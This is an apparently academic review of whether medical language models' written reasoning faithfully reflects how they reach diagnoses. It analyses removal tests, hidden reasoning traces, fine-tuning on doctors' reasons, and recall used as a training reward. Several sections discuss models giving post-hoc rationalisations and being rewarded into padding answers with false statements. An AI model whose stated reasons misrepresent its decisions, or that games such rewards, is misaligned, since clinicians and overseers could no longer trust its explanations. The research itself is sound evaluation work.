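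In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and listed the main clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. This share averaged 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong, a pattern they call the "correctness paradox".

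Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large artery leaving her heart instead of two. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks which further finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone and gave suspected DiGeorge syndrome as its reason. This genetic condition can affect the face, heart and parathyroid glands.

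| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, giving a score of 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the two concepts whose removal did not change the answer "post-hoc rationalisations", meaning reasons added after the model had reached its answer.

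That reading is harsh, because the heart defect is strongly associated with DiGeorge syndrome and a good doctor might give the same answer without the facial features. The mother's exposure to lithium and alcohol could also explain the baby's abnormalities. Removing that exposure from the case description should therefore make the original answer more likely, so a careful reasoner wouldn't change the answer then either.

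The score of 0.60 is also doubtful because it counts DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, which are the model's conclusions, not findings in the case. It is unclear what the researchers removed for these two. Counting only the three findings gives a score of 0.33. GPT-4o-mini's answer was also unstable, changing once when the researchers reworded the case three times with the intention of keeping all the clinical details.

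### Redundant evidence

Several independent findings often support a correct diagnosis, and it should still hold if one is removed. Suppose the man with chest pain has either a dissection or a heart attack. Before the model considers the spread of pain to his back or the difference between his arms, the odds of dissection are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Each finding independently multiplies those odds by ten.

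With both findings, the odds of dissection are 25 to 1, a probability of 96%. With either one alone, they are 2.5 to 1, or 71%, so dissection is still the better answer. Removing one finding at a time therefore never changes the diagnosis, and the model scores zero even though it used both findings correctly. Losing a finding should make the model less certain, but a test that records only the final answer can't detect that.

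Afolabi and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because removing one step at a time misses interactions between steps. Bolla and colleagues list redundant clues among their limitations. A low score can therefore come from either a false explanation or a true explanation of a well-supported diagnosis.

### Easy questions and unstable answers

Redundancy could also explain much of the gap between correct and incorrect answers, because easy questions tend to have more evidence pointing to the right option. Bolla and colleagues classified questions as easy if most of the models answered them correctly. For MiniMax-M2.5, 3.5% of removals changed the answer on easy questions, compared with 38.2% on hard ones.

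Suppose that, in a set of 100 questions, removals change the answer 15% of the time on easy questions and 45% of the time on hard ones, whether or not the original answer was correct.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **70 easy questions** | 66 | 4 |
| **30 hard questions** | 12 | 18 |
| **Average share of removals that change the answer** | 20% | 40% |

These averages are close to the reported 0.212 and 0.398, even though correctness makes no difference within either group. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally hard questions would be a better test, but with only 23 hard questions in the study, the result would be imprecise.

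The models also change some answers when asked the same question again. When Bolla and colleagues asked the models each unaltered question ten times, the share of matching answers ranged from 73% for OpenBioLLM-8B to 96% for MedGemma-27B and averaged about 88%, so two attempts at the same question would disagree at least 12% of the time on average. If the removal test used the same randomness setting, about half of the 23.3% could be changes that would have happened without the removal.

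This instability probably contributes to the "correctness paradox" too. Models tend to be less consistent on harder questions, which they also get wrong more often. Bolla and colleagues found that less consistent answers changed more often after a removal (a Spearman correlation of −0.466 between consistency and the removal score). They take this as a warning against trusting consistent answers. A simpler explanation is that answers that often change on their own will also often change after a removal. Asking each question again without removing anything would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

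### Removing findings in groups

Removing several findings together can distinguish redundant evidence from a false explanation. Suppose Models J and K both diagnose dissection and cite the spread of pain to the back and the difference between the arms. Model J relied on those two findings, but Model K relied on the sudden onset and the patient's long-standing high blood pressure, neither of which it cited.

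| Removed from the case | Model J's answer | Model K's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of pain to the back | Dissection | Dissection |
| Difference between the arms | Dissection | Dissection |
| Both | Heart attack | Dissection |

Removing one finding at a time gives both models a score of zero. Only removing both findings together shows that Model J's answer depended on the evidence it cited and that Model K's did not.

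Five cited findings form 31 possible groups, counting single findings, so a researcher could test them all. Any diagnosis will fail if enough of the case is removed, so as a control the researcher could remove an equal number of findings that the model did not cite. If those removals changed the answer just as often, the cited findings would be no more important to the model than the rest of the case.

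Another approach is to change a finding so that the original diagnosis becomes wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which has 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. The remaining findings no longer justify the original diagnosis, so redundant evidence is not a valid reason to keep it.

Xu and colleagues also changed details of medical questions, for example by turning "acute" into "chronic" or "reports fever" into "does not report fever". Across 11 open models, 72.9% of the changes neither appeared in the reasoning nor altered the answer. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and named the same drug.

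That example is a clear failure to read the question, but many of the cases in the 72.9% are harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right to keep it. A good explanation also doesn't need to mention every detail.

The more informative cases are those in which the answer did change, which happened after about 19.5% of the changes to case details. In about 85% of those cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail. Both figures are calculated from the published percentages. The models always generated their most likely next word, so random variation shouldn't explain the different answers. Some of the omissions may be harmless, since a model may stop discussing fever when the case no longer includes one. Still, readers often couldn't tell from the reasoning what had changed the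 answer.

### Removing steps from the trace

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted sentences from the models' reasoning instead of findings from the case. On medical exam questions, deleting one sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4.

They argue that redundancy can't explain very low scores. If a model had *k* independent lines of reasoning, each enough to reach the answer, they claim deleting a step would change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% on judging whether film reviews were positive would imply 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, which is absurd.

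But the argument fails, because the score can be much lower than the maximum of 1/*k*. If just two lines of reasoning are each sufficient, breaking one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes and the score is zero.

The highest scores are doubtful too. On the film reviews, deleting a sentence of o4-mini's reasoning changed its answer 88% of the time, which Basu and Chakraborty regard as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they gave the model only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time, while guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match that answer about half the time. The model may often have returned no usable answer to the altered prompts, which the test would have counted as a change.

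Deleting a single step also has little effect in mathematics, where a model often has to work the answer out. Zhai and colleagues found that, for more than 90% of steps, deleting that step alone left the answer unchanged, at every level of difficulty. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removes steps in groups because removing one often has no measurable effect.

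If a model still has access to the case, removing more of its written reasoning doesn't establish whether that reasoning produced the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues deleted, reordered or altered steps in the traces of 14 models, or cut the traces in half, and accuracy typically stayed the same. The models' answers may not have depended on the traces, or the models could have solved the questions again. Nine open models were about as accurate when they answered without any written reasoning (median difference 0.4 percentage points). Exam questions that a model can answer directly are a poor test of whether it needs written reasoning on harder cases.

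Difficulty seems to affect how much of the written reasoning is redundant. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), 58% of the reasoning was redundant on easy items and 34% on hard ones. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference without deleting any of the reasoning. They trained a small program to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the models' internal activity during reasoning.

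On general-knowledge questions, the program could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was apparent from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the program's accuracy rose gradually as the reasoning went on, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the models once the program was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, while the models' accuracy stayed similar.

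The redundancy objection therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answers to easy questions. Well-supported answers survive removals, but the models also seem to reach many of those answers before writing their reasons. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may still matter more on the difficult cases Wu and colleagues used than on exam questions, though nobody seems to have run a removal test on those cases.

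### Hidden and summarised traces

Researchers need the full text of a trace to remove a step from it or to score its recall. They can read and edit everything an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes before its answer, but the companies behind many leading closed models hide that text, as OpenAI does for o3.

According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API also returns only a summary, and that such summaries are a small fraction of the length of the hidden reasoning.

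A recall score can therefore describe three different kinds of text.

| Text scored | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The model, before its answer | DeepSeek-R1 on MedCaseReasoning |
| Summary of the trace | Another model | Claude with summaries switched on |
| Explanation on request | The model, possibly after hidden reasoning | GPT-5.0 in *MedGuideX* |

These scores are not comparable. With the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's recall would fall from 64.2% to 42.8% if a summary left out a third of the reasons its trace had covered. That is below the 45.1% of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

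The traces Patel compared are also explanations the models wrote on request, since all five models are closed. They are better evidence of how a model presents a case than of how it reached the diagnosis. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who treat traces as evidence of reasoning also test whether the traces represent the model's decision process.

Outsiders can't run every such test on a closed model. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that the company's interface rejects reasoning that a developer has edited, reordered or partly deleted, so nobody outside the company can use the interface to remove a step from Claude's hidden trace. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains related restrictions as protection against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

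When a closed model's intermediate reasoning is hidden, evaluators can still remove findings from the case, because this test requires only the case and the model's answer. It can show whether the diagnosis depended on the evidence in the model's explanation.

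## Whether training models to cover clinicians' reasons improves diagnosis

Training a model on doctors' reasons comes closest to an experiment on whether covering more of those reasons improves diagnosis, because it changes the model itself, while removal tests change only the case or the trace. Wu and colleagues trained three small models on the reasons in their case reports, and recall and accuracy rose in all three. But a later study suggests that training on the diagnoses alone would have raised accuracy almost as much.

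### From reasons to training text

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, in this case 13,092 cases kept apart from the test set. The reference reasons are a numbered list of summaries and quotations, which does not resemble a reasoning trace, so a language model first had to "stitch" each list into continuous prose. This model received the case, the reasons and the final diagnosis. The prompt required it to use every reason, add none of its own, and copy the doctors' words where possible.

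For the woman with abscesses in both Bartholin's glands, the three reasons became a paragraph of just under 70 words that ends with the diagnosis. During fine-tuning, a model learns to write such a paragraph and the diagnosis when given only the case.

Each model combined the doctors' reasons into its own training traces. A stronger model could have added its own medical knowledge to the traces, and any improvement might have come from that knowledge. This precaution applied only to the last step, because o4-mini had already selected and summarised the reasons, though their content still came from the doctors.

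### Recall and accuracy before and after

| Model | Reasoning recall | Ten-attempt accuracy | Ten-attempt accuracy on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% to 52.2% | 38.2% to 50.1% | 29.5% to 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% to 48.5% | 33.2% to 47.9% | 21.2% to 30.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% to 48.6% | 28.7% to 42.5% | 12.3% to 25.2% |

On the main test, the average relative gain is about 29% for reasoning recall and 41% for diagnostic accuracy. The paper's abstract and introduction swap these two figures, which makes the training appear to improve reasoning more than diagnosis.

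Of the three models, Llama gained the least in recall (3.4 points) and the most in accuracy (14.7 points). This would be surprising if better coverage were the main cause of better diagnosis. Three models are too few to show that the two gains are unrelated, but Llama's accuracy, at least, seems to have improved for some other reason.

Llama's small gain in recall may result from its better diagnoses. Wu and colleagues scored a correct trace whenever they had one, which favours models that are right more often. If, as before, correct traces cover 60% of the reasons and wrong ones 40%, a rise of 14.7 points in ten-attempt accuracy would add 2.9 points to recall (0.2 × 14.7), which is nearly all of Llama's gain. The same calculation explains only 2.4 of MedReason-8B's 11.5 points and 2.8 of Qwen's 16.2, so those two models do seem to cover more of the doctors' reasons.

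The journal cases are a useful check because none of them was in the training data and Wu and colleagues extracted them by hand, so the gains there can't come merely from learning how o4-mini rewrites a case report. The evidence of improvement is weak for MedReason-8B, though, because its confidence intervals before and after training overlap and its single-attempt accuracy rose only from 16.9% to 17.9%, or three more cases out of 302. Wu and colleagues don't report recall on these cases, so it's unclear whether the models' coverage improved there too.

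They also point out that the trained MedReason-8B outperformed the far larger DeepSeek-R1, but it did so only on the main test and only with ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead on a single attempt (32.0% against 30.3%) and well ahead on the journal cases (43.7% against 34.8% with ten attempts).

### What else the training teaches

A model trained on 13,000 case reports with their diagnoses learns more than how to argue for a diagnosis. It also learns which rare diseases doctors tend to write about, which findings go with them, and the style of a case report. The stitching prompt specified the present tense and the third person, yet the fine-tuned Llama's trace for the patient with Wilson disease begins "We first considered", as a doctor's published account might.

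Some of the improvement in accuracy across the test could also come from learning the expected form of answer, since the reference diagnosis is always the name of a single disease. Llama's original answer for that patient, "post-liver-transplant psychosis", describes the circumstances more than it names a disease, unlike its answer after training, "schizophrenia".

There is better evidence that training on case reports teaches specific diseases. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) had a "teacher" model with 8 billion parameters write the reasoning for 18,388 rare disease cases after seeing each correct diagnosis. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the cases with this reasoning, then tested both models on new cases of the same diseases without showing either one the answer.

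| Diseases in the test | Typical number of training cases | Trained model's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the fewest training cases | 7 | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Quarter with the most training cases | 59 | 29.8% | 17.7% |

The trained model outperformed its teacher only on diseases that appeared often in its training data, whereas a general improvement in reasoning should also help with unfamiliar diseases. The teacher's accuracy did not depend significantly on how often a disease appeared in that data, so the frequent diseases were probably not just easier. Singh and colleagues caution that memorising typical presentations or learning the answer format could produce the same pattern.

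They also found that a simple search program, which copied the diagnosis from the case with the most similar wording, did better than either model. It was right 39.4% of the time, about twice as often as the trained model (19.6%). Distinctive words in a case report can evidently identify a rare disease without any reasoning. Wu and colleagues could check for a similar effect by comparing the gains on test diseases that occur in their training cases with the gains on those that don't.

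A teacher model that is given the answer before writing traces can also pass on phrases that refer to it. In Singh and colleagues' study, the teacher often wrote that "the ground truth" was a particular disease. A student trained on the unedited traces used the phrase in 33.9% of test cases, and in 89.1% of those it named the wrong disease. Deleting the phrase from the training text raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The model that stitches together the MedCaseReasoning traces is also given the diagnosis. The printed examples don't contain the phrase, but they move straight through the alternatives to the right answer, as if written by someone who already knew it.

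### Training on diagnoses alone

Measuring what the doctors' reasons add requires training two copies of a model on the same cases, one with the reasons and one with only the diagnoses. Wu and colleagues didn't do this, but Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models both ways on MedCaseReasoning while testing their own method in *From Answers to Arguments*.

They scored reasoning with a scheme that draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of what an argument should contain. Language-model judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 on its use of the evidence, the link from evidence to diagnosis, the medical principles behind that link, the treatment of alternatives, and the stated degree of certainty. The reasoning score is the average of these ratings, rescaled from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

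| Training | Accuracy score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | 31.72 | 63.74 |
| Diagnoses and doctors' reasons | 32.08 | 60.79 |
| Model-written arguments with all the parts above | 30.12 | 70.78 |
| The same arguments, then rewards for correct diagnoses | 32.81 | 73.12 |

Without training, the model scored 25.68 for accuracy when asked to reason first. Training on the diagnoses alone added 6.0 points, and including the doctors' reasons added only another 0.36. For the other three models, the reasons added 0.11 to 0.35 points. Zhan and colleagues don't report a significance test for these differences. In another comparison between two similar methods, the margin of error was about half a point either way, so the true benefit could easily be zero.

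The reasoning score fell slightly when training included the doctors' reasons. Zhan and colleagues suggest this is because the released traces are noisy and don't follow the structure needed for a high score. This seems likely, since a short paragraph mostly about ruling out other diseases will rarely include how certain the diagnosis is. The fall is therefore weak evidence that training on the reasons made the models' thinking worse.

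The last two rows tell us more about how reasoning relates to diagnosis. Training on fully structured arguments gave a reasoning score 7 points higher than training on diagnoses alone, but slightly lower accuracy, so better-looking arguments did not by themselves improve diagnosis. Rewarding the model only for correct diagnoses (with a small penalty for unreadable output) then raised both scores, so practice at diagnosis seems to have improved the arguments a little.

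This study comes closest to the missing control, but it has serious weaknesses. Its accuracy score is an average rating that gives half credit for a partly correct diagnosis, so 32.08 does not mean that 32% of the diagnoses were right. The study also did not measure recall, so it can't show whether training on diagnoses alone raises recall too. If it does, covering more reasons would look like a by-product of knowing more diseases.

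The accuracy scores also look odd, because Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B come from different companies yet score within 0.1 points of each other under all nine methods the paper compares. Even two equally good models would usually differ by about a point on 897 cases, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

On MedFound, a separate set of real clinical cases, the reasons may have helped a bit more. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.8 points higher for accuracy and 1.8 points higher for reasoning when its training included them. That fits the idea that reasons help a model with unfamiliar cases, but the difference is small and comes from a single model. Accuracy on MedCaseReasoning can also improve without doctors' reasons, as it did with most versions of *MedGuideX*'s training on questions derived from guidelines.

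### Better answers with worse reasoning

Training on written reasoning can raise accuracy while making the reasoning less correct. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote for US licensing-exam questions. They asked the model each question 64 times and took its most common answer. This answer was right 74.7% of the time before training and 84.4% afterwards.

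Another model, Kimi-K2.6, checked the reasoning step by step and marked 30.6% of the steps as wrong before training and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's steps. A clinician who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them also found that the error rate rose, from 27.4% to 40.7%. Even on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

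Training changed the model's most common answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the right option had been the second most common answer before training. A small shift in how often the model chose each option was enough to put the right one first, and that shift didn't require a sound argument.

Steps that proposed or compared possible diagnoses got worse than any other kind, with errors rising from 31.1% to 61.8%. Recall depends heavily on such steps, but it would not reflect the change because false statements don't affect the score.

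These results may not apply to training on doctors' reasons, because the teacher was a language model and the questions were multiple-choice, which gives a model far more help than an open request for a diagnosis. The effect also depended on the model, since Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, improved in both accuracy and correctness. Still, the study shows that a rise in accuracy after training on reasoning is not good evidence that the reasoning improved.

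### Recall as a reward

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate particular texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Recall is an obvious choice of score because a computer can calculate it for thousands of cases.

Some methods train models to reason more comprehensively without measuring whether they cover a clinician's reasons. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is one example. Its scoring program gives 10 points for a correct multiple-choice answer and another 1.5 if the model separates its first impression from its analysis and refers back to that analysis in its conclusion. The model can earn a further 0.5 for avoiding irrelevant text. Gu, Zhou and colleagues added this last reward partly because rewarding comprehensiveness can encourage irrelevant text.

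The resulting model correctly answered 53.1% of the licensing-exam questions used for training, against 51.1% for a model rewarded mainly for correct answers. It also did better on two other sets of questions (58.1% against 48.9%, and 16.1% against 12.6%). These results suggest that rewarding an orderly layout doesn't harm accuracy and may improve it, but they provide little evidence about the effect of rewarding recall.

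Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, came much closer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning that led to the correct answer for each training case, and other models reduced it to a network of medical concepts and the links between them. One part of the reward is

|*G*\* ∩ *G*| / |*G*\*|

where *G*\* is the set of links in the reference network and *G* is the set of links in the model's own reasoning. They call this "structural correctness", but it has exactly the same form as recall. The other two parts of the reasoning reward measure how many reference concepts the model covers and how many of the reference links join up into one chain. None of the three subtracts anything for a false statement.

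The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, diagnosed 16.8% of the MedCaseReasoning test cases correctly. Fine-tuning on written reasoning raised this to 28.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 31.6%, or 26 more cases out of 897. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and following the format as well as coverage of clinicians' reasons, so coverage may not have caused this last gain. In Zhan and colleagues' study, rewarding correct diagnoses without rewarding coverage raised the accuracy score by 2.7 points, about as much as the 2.9 points here. The two studies score accuracy differently, but the comparison gives little reason to think coverage added much.

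Extra statements never lower recall, so rewarding recall would also encourage a model to add them. For the man with chest pain, a model could probably cover all three reference reasons by repeating every finding and arguing against every other cause it could name. Training would then reinforce the whole text, including any false claims.

Giving coverage a small weight wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Mu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both used variants of a method that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same case. If *r* is an answer's reward, training depends on

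(*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at the chest pain case all wrongly diagnose a heart attack, and cover none, one, one and two of the three reasons. None gets points for its diagnosis, so their points differ only because of coverage. The last attempt scores about 1.4 and the first about −1.4, whether full coverage is worth a whole point or a hundredth of one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

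On hard cases, every attempt would often be wrong. Even after fine-tuning, MedReason-8B failed on all ten attempts in half of the MedCaseReasoning test cases. The model would learn nothing from such cases if it were rewarded only for correct diagnoses, but it could learn from them if it were rewarded for covering clinicians' reasons. However, it might learn to write longer lists in support of wrong answers. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model would limit this, but it doesn't target false statements.

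Researchers could reward coverage only when the diagnosis is correct. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) applies a similar rule to a different kind of coverage, which concerns records that contain images. This coverage alone earns no credit for diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward depend on how high the true disease ranks in the model's list and penalizes exploiting the scoring, so a model gains little by adding the right disease at the bottom of a long list. Neither rule would stop a model from padding a correct diagnosis with false reasons. Preventing that would require a deduction for each false statement.

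Training on the visible text can also change a model's written reasoning without changing how it reaches a diagnosis. For example, a model rewarded for recall might learn to add the doctors' reasons after it had reached a diagnosis. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one only for correct diagnoses and the other for both correct diagnoses and recall, and compare their accuracy on new cases. Clinicians would also need to check the reasoning for errors, because recall would no longer be an independent measure of its quality.
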